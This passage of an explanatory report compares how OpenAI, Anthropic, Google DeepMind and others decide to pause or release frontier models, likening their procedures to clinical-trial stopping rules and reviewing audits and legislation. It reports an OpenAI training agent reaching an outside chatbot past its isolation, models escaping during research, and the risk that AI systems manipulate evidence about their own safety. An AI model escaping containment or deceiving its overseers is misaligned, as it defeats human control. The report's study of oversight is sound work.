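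| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release | After OpenAI had strengthened and tested its controls |
| August | The largest planned training run | On 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | After an investigation and new barriers to the internet |

OpenAI announced these pauses in the company's name, and TNW observed in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. Altman publicly defended the decision, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety work. There is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the pauses, so the closest clinical comparison is a sponsor that halts its own trial, as Intellia did. But Intellia needed the FDA's permission to restart, whereas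 OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new security standards caused significant expense and research delays. While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved, much as a trial might test a lower dose before a higher one.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August decision and argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the decision a legitimate effort. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment, or whether it does what its developers intend. Drug sponsors also face market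 pressure, but they cannot shorten a safety review without applying for an amendment.

In August OpenAI also adopted something close to a stopping rule. When a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule covers tool-using training and tests for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Like the French rule after Rennes, it does not require anyone to prove the danger is real before stopping.

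An incident on 20 September showed how hard such a rule is to follow. An agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff missed it by about two hours. OpenAI then began the pause that lasted until 1 October.

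### Faster halts and earlier reviews

OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central halt system that covers all its research computing. The company says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program, and the models also stop if Control Room itself fails. The nearest clinical equivalent is the online enrolment system in the melatonin trial, which could close a dose at every hospital at once.

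The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop. It is unclear how much of the delay on 20 September came from making that decision rather than carrying it out. If most of it came from the decision, a faster switch would have saved little time.

OpenAI set out its wider procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model now goes through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves from one to the next.

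| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

These steps resemble dose escalation more closely than the original framework did, because each one exposes more people and systems to the same model. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk. Before that move, staff test how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect bad intentions in its reasoning. Outside testers also evaluate the most capable models before release.

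日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This optional review is a weaker check than the approval a dose increase normally needs. When staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the advisory group decides. By contrast, the law requires a drug sponsor to report serious unexpected reactions to the regulator.

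A review before staff use would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, since the models escaped during research. OpenAI has begun to address this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

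OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Dose-escalation committees face similar uncertainty with a new drug. OpenAI could borrow their method by pausing training at intervals for a review and limiting how far the model's capabilities may rise between reviews.

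## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers decide

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the policy gives the decision to two people, and gives a smaller role to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

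### From a Risk Report to a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes what the company's models can do, how Anthropic limits the danger, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. It covers every publicly available model, and any model used only by Anthropic's staff that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

At Anthropic, staff who specialise in each risk assess it and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave this job to "separate internal reviewers". Under the current text, the company will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", so the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the authors. Anthropic appears to have made the change in version 3.1, which it described as mostly clarification.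 The same people may still review the reports, but the old rule was worth keeping because authors rarely find the gaps in their own analysis.

The report and the feedback go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic's plans can go ahead. The procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors and trustees can therefore read objections that the executives rejected, but normally only after the decision.

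A dose-escalation committee meets before every increase, whereas Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model that only its staff use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews whether the decision to start using the model still seems reasonable. Some checking happens earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviews before internal deployment and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

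The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one employee. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. A medical monitor with comparable duties would help write the trial protocol, resolve its ambiguities and investigate complaints that someone had violated it.

The policy has some protections against this. Staff can report a violation to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. At least 200 employees also see the complete Risk Report. Before July, everyone with regular clearance could read it, but Anthropic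 now considers some of the material too sensitive to share that widely.

### When the board and the trust must approve

Suppose tests show that a new model could help a skilled team build a biological weapon, and Anthropic cannot fully prevent this. The company might argue that two competitors already sell models that give the same help, so withholding its own would make the world little safer. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the Risk Report alone, and the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it.

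Anthropic must then also use the report to compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. It also has to describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is the only point at which Anthropic needs approval from people outside management before it proceeds, and it comes where the temptation to make excuses is greatest. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role. In practice, the executives who approve the report probably decide. If they conclude in the report that the remaining risk is low, they need nobody else's approval, so an optimistic assessment would face less scrutiny than a frank one.

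### The commitment that version 3.0 replaced

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was much closer to a trial's stopping rule. In version 2.2 (2025), the company called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Each capability level had matching safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

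Anthropic widened an exception to its restrictions over time. The 2023 version let it loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections, whatever other companies do. It moved some stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will promote them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

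Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped to build better safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

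Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that pass a high threshold for speeding up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match their protections before continuing. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In version 3.1, it added that it remains free to pause at any time.

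Williams and Freund reply that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause is expensive, so it would have been a credible warning, and it might have pushed governments and other companies to act. Anthropic would not achieve the same effect by admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report and then defending the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks and cite Anthropic as the reason. They point out that Anthropic could have added commitments that require little effort and do not depend on anyone else, such as requiring the board's approval for models above a certain capability level.

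Other critics felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but that people easily got the impression it had bound itself to pause. He accepts part of the blame for this on Anthropic's behalf.

The argument against stopping alone is stronger for AI than for drugs. FDA can halt any US trial, so a drug sponsor that stops for safety does not usually leave the field to a competitor with no oversight. But Anthropic's old policy already had an exception for careless competitors, and version 3.0 changed the default. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what competitors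 are doing, the new default favours continuing rather than waiting, as the old one did.

There is also some tension with Anthropic's account of how it influences the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices because good candidates prefer employers that have them. If this works as well as Amodei believes, competitors might copy a pause too. He could fairly answer that a pause is a much larger sacrifice than most of the practices they have copied.

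Williams and Freund eventually came to a fairly favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their preference is reasonable on grounds of honesty, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's reports about itself, so outside review becomes more important.

### Rules for external reviewers

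Anthropic must have an outside organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge whether the conclusions are right. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare that the redactions are that extensive.

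The trust can also request a review at any other time. Anthropic (2026) gave it this power in version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April. The same update let the trustees veto the choice of reviewers, on which Anthropic had previously only consulted them. It also entitled them to regular briefings on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, so they do not have to wait for a finished report.

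The rules for reviewers compare quite well with those for a DMC.

| | External reviewer of a Risk Report | DMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Usually the sponsor |
| Financial interests | None in Anthropic, for the organisation, the people doing the review or their superiors | FDA advises against ongoing ties beyond the fee |
| Personal ties | No family members, partners or housemates at Anthropic | Depends on the charter |
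| Access | The full report, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require redactions | Results compared by treatment group |
| Timing | Receives the report within a week of the board and trust, and has 30 days to comment | Reviews results while the trial runs |
| Publication | Publishes its findings, without confidential details | Members usually owe the sponsor confidentiality |

Reviewers need relevant expertise and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, list their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk. They may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

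The weakness is that the 30 days for a Risk Report usually begin after the executives have decided, whereas a DMC can recommend stopping before more patients take the drug. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, but even those reviews would usually come after the executives' decision.

Anthropic has had METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review several of its reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. A DMC that reached the same view of a trial's safety data would probably have asked for more analysis before the next dose increase. Anthropic had no duty to wait, and it continued to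 release more capable models.

Reviewers have also had varying degrees of freedom. In October, METR published the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report, and they expected different terms in future.

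In November METR had much greater access, which made redaction more of a problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

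### The threshold for automated research

Outside review becomes compulsory at a threshold meant to mark when AI greatly speeds up its own development. The threshold is met if a model replaces all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double speed would therefore need growth of about 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

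Anthropic has had trouble defining this. It gave a definition in version 3.0, clarified it in 3.1 and revised it in July in 3.4. That revision excludes steady or slowing progress, even if AI makes the progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. The reasoning is that other causes of slowdown might keep offsetting the help from AI, preventing runaway acceleration.

The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August Risk Report applied to. In that report Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from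 figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

There is no sign that Anthropic changed the definition to get the answer it wanted. But when an estimate is so close to the limit, small changes in wording can change the result. A trial sponsor would normally need a substantial amendment to rewrite a stopping rule during a trial. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

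On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the company's share prospectus and found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. On 9 November it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

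It is sensible to act on a forecast, since progress is measured only after the research that caused it. Committees also forecast when they use drug levels at one dose to predict levels at the next. Anthropic has not published how much acceleration it expects, from which models or when, so outsiders cannot easily assess its forecast.

Meeting the threshold does not stop any work. Anthropic plans instead to record all critical development activity, use AI to search the records for threats from people or models, and pursue ambitious security research. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and report on its progress, subject to outside review. These are useful precautions, but a safety review committee would halt dose escalation when a stopping rule was met, then decide which precautions were enough.

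### Who can remove whom

The trust's strongest power is to appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, which isn't tied to any particular model. Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker explains that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which gives them control over the other three board seats.

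Outside shareholders who wanted faster releases therefore could not take over the board if the founders and the trust opposed them. The trustees could not directly dismiss Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer. They would have to replace directors, and the new board could then replace the chief executive, as boards ordinarily can. That might work against a leader who repeatedly ignored warnings, but it is too slow to stop a release planned for the following week. The officer seems to have less protection than the directors, because the policy describes the post as a staff position and contains no special rule on dismissal.

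Amodei, as a founder, also belongs to the group that controls the three remaining seats, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found nothing explicit in the prospectus requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

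The power to remove an executive can fail even when the law is clear. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The trustees at Anthropic could face similar pressure, especially now that many outside investors own its shares.

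Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a way to speak in public. Few DMCs have anything comparable, although an annual commentary would come too late for an urgent warning.

### The delay to the next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The two main reasons for the delay were to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027, according to Nolan's *Anthropic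 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

Lotz and Nolan both attribute the decision to the company. Neither says who made it or mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust. As far as the published explanations show, nothing in the policy required the delay. The closest clinical parallel is a sponsor that decides to wait longer between cohorts although no stopping rule has been met.

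The decision is some evidence of restraint. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped before training; if it had waited until just before release, it would already have had a more dangerous model on its computers. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, though they may be less patient with a long one.

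Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is similar to the observation period between cohorts. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. How much the wait protects anyone will depend on what staff look for during it and who can extend it.

Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. A protocol would turn such a statement into a rule by specifying what evidence requires a stop and who must act on it.

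### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have disclosed less about how they decide. The arrangements below come from frameworks they published in 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

Google DeepMind named the most committees. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that approaches a dangerous level of capability needs a response plan approved by internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached such a level cannot be generally released until the appropriate body accepts the safety case. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The process resembles dose escalation, where the next step also needs a committee's approval, but Google's councils are part of the company, and outsiders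 cannot easily tell which one makes the final decision.

Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates, make the decision. Staff send them the test results and a recommendation. The recommendation has to show that safeguards have reduced the risk and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

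Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company's leaders decide after product teams and other reviewers have assessed the remaining risk. Meta will not release a model it rates as high risk, and it will stop developing one it rates as critical until it can reduce the danger. xAI, which makes the Grok models, relies on individuals. In August 2025 it described "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, and said it might temporarily shut down a system in an emergency.

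None of the four gave anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

### The developers compared

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can halt | Who outside management is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialist staff, in the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The two executives, or the board. The trust can withhold approval in marginal-risk cases or replace directors | The board and trust after each report, and the public in redacted form |
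| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Management, or the Safety and Security Committee for releases | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, in a response plan or safety case | Internal councils | The councils, by withholding approval | Governments, if a model poses a serious risk that Google has not reduced |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff, with test results | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers | The board, through its general oversight |
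| Meta (2025) | Product teams and other reviewers | Company leaders | The same leaders | No specific body named |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Not clearly stated | The company, in an emergency | Law enforcement, if there is an imminent threat |

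## Outside auditors, regulators and proposed boards for AI

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia met President Donald Trump at the White House and promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. The first five companies develop frontier models, and Nvidia makes the chips that many developers use. The leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

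### The accord and its deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and keeps them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

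The accord set no dates, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

Trump then appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). In October the task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed.

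| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

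The board meeting is the weakest of these commitments. The companies only "will aim to" hold it by that date, according to the White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. If the auditor starts in January, the board committee may have little to review at its first meeting except the company's own plans and staff reports.

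### When an auditor finds a failure

Under the accord, if an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of its training runs, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which has to see that the company fixes it. As Mascellino describes the accord, it does not give the auditor the authority to pause training, delay a release or warn a regulator, and the committee has no stated power to stop work until the problem is fixed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but that power comes from OpenAI's agreement with California.

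The accord also creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). That seems optimistic, because competitors can rarely see inside each other's training runs. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so it might have a case against a company that publicly announced an audit and never commissioned one. But such a case would punish the false statement without taking the unsafe model out of use.

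The accord does not specify who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. Desai's criticism is sound, though she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. FDA's guidance on DMCs and Anthropic's policy on external reviewers both restrict financial ties, but the accord does not impose such a restriction on all six companies.

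Financial auditing shows that even detailed rules may not be enough. *THIS INDUSTRY IS A JOKE* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined KPMG's audits of three American banks that collapsed in 2023. The staff found that KPMG had known for years about problems that led to the failures. KPMG completed its audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed, without acknowledging at least six known threats to the bank's survival. KPMG has stood by its audits. The law required the banks to be audited, and the auditors answered to a specialised regulator. Under the accord, AI audits are not required by law, the auditors have no such regulator, and the company that pays for an audit can choose a different auditor next time.

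Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for much more. It argued in a letter, published by ARI (2026), that audits should be mandatory and independent and that the government should set the standards.

### Government powers to stop a model

The US government has no general power over frontier models comparable to the FDA's clinical hold. In June 2026 Trump ordered a review scheme that gives national security agencies early access to some models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot use it to approve or block a release.

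Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table adds the laws of California, New York and the European Union, as of early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Who assesses models from outside | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models |
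| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent verification organisations | Any release it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Dangerous releases, with separate emergency orders |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, unless the company chooses | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody, unless the company chooses | Nothing |
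| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding and the code is voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Sale or use of a model in the EU |

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Under MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This is stricter than the rule for clinical trials, which can normally begin if FDA does not object within 30 days, and closer to the rule for new drugs, which companies cannot sell until FDA approves them. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already feel some pressure to seek informal approval.

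Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Under the SAFE bill, government evaluators would test models before the company's own staff could use them, as well as before a public release. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, similar to a limit on the size of the step between two doses. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

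The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have the equivalent of FDA's clinical hold without the kind of safety reports FDA uses to decide when to impose one. In the Gelsinger trial, FDA had the power to intervene but did not receive the reports in time.

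None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE is the only one with a sponsor from each party, and it has only one Republican backer. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925. That version would have set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

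Eleven earlier AI bills had also stalled by mid-September. Committees had passed them, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The three current proposals, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They may also have to overcome a veto, since Trump promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" the technology.

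### What state and European laws require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that uses no outsiders could probably comply by saying so. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law contains no procedure for stopping a model.

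New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

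The European Union's rules come closest to a clinical hold. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing them and checking that the management works. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight role. Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

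The code also calls for independent external evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is practical while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow.

Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act still applies to Meta. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply only to models on the EU market, so a dangerous training run in California could continue. An EU country's power over a clinical trial is likewise limited to its own territory.

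### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who comes once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared for the visit. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. In his November essay, he calls for laws requiring them, along with risk assessments and audits. He also proposes limits on how fast frontier AI advances and a separate speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement.

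An embedded evaluator's advantage is access to raw evidence, which DMC members usually lack. The evaluator could read the original test results behind a Risk Report and ask the people who ran the tests what went wrong.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wants the law to require every company to have them. A legal requirement would stop companies from ending the arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable, as they can when it is voluntary. Monitors could still grow loyal to the people they work with every day. Rotating them between companies might help, though companies would worry about monitors taking their secrets to competitors. Access also gives monitors no authority, so one who saw a dangerous run would still need someone else to stop it.

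Anthropic's lobbying has made some people wary of its proposals. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei published his five principles six weeks later. The speed limit in particular is ambitious, but how far it would bind Anthropic depends on wording that Congress has not yet written.

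### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages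 about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

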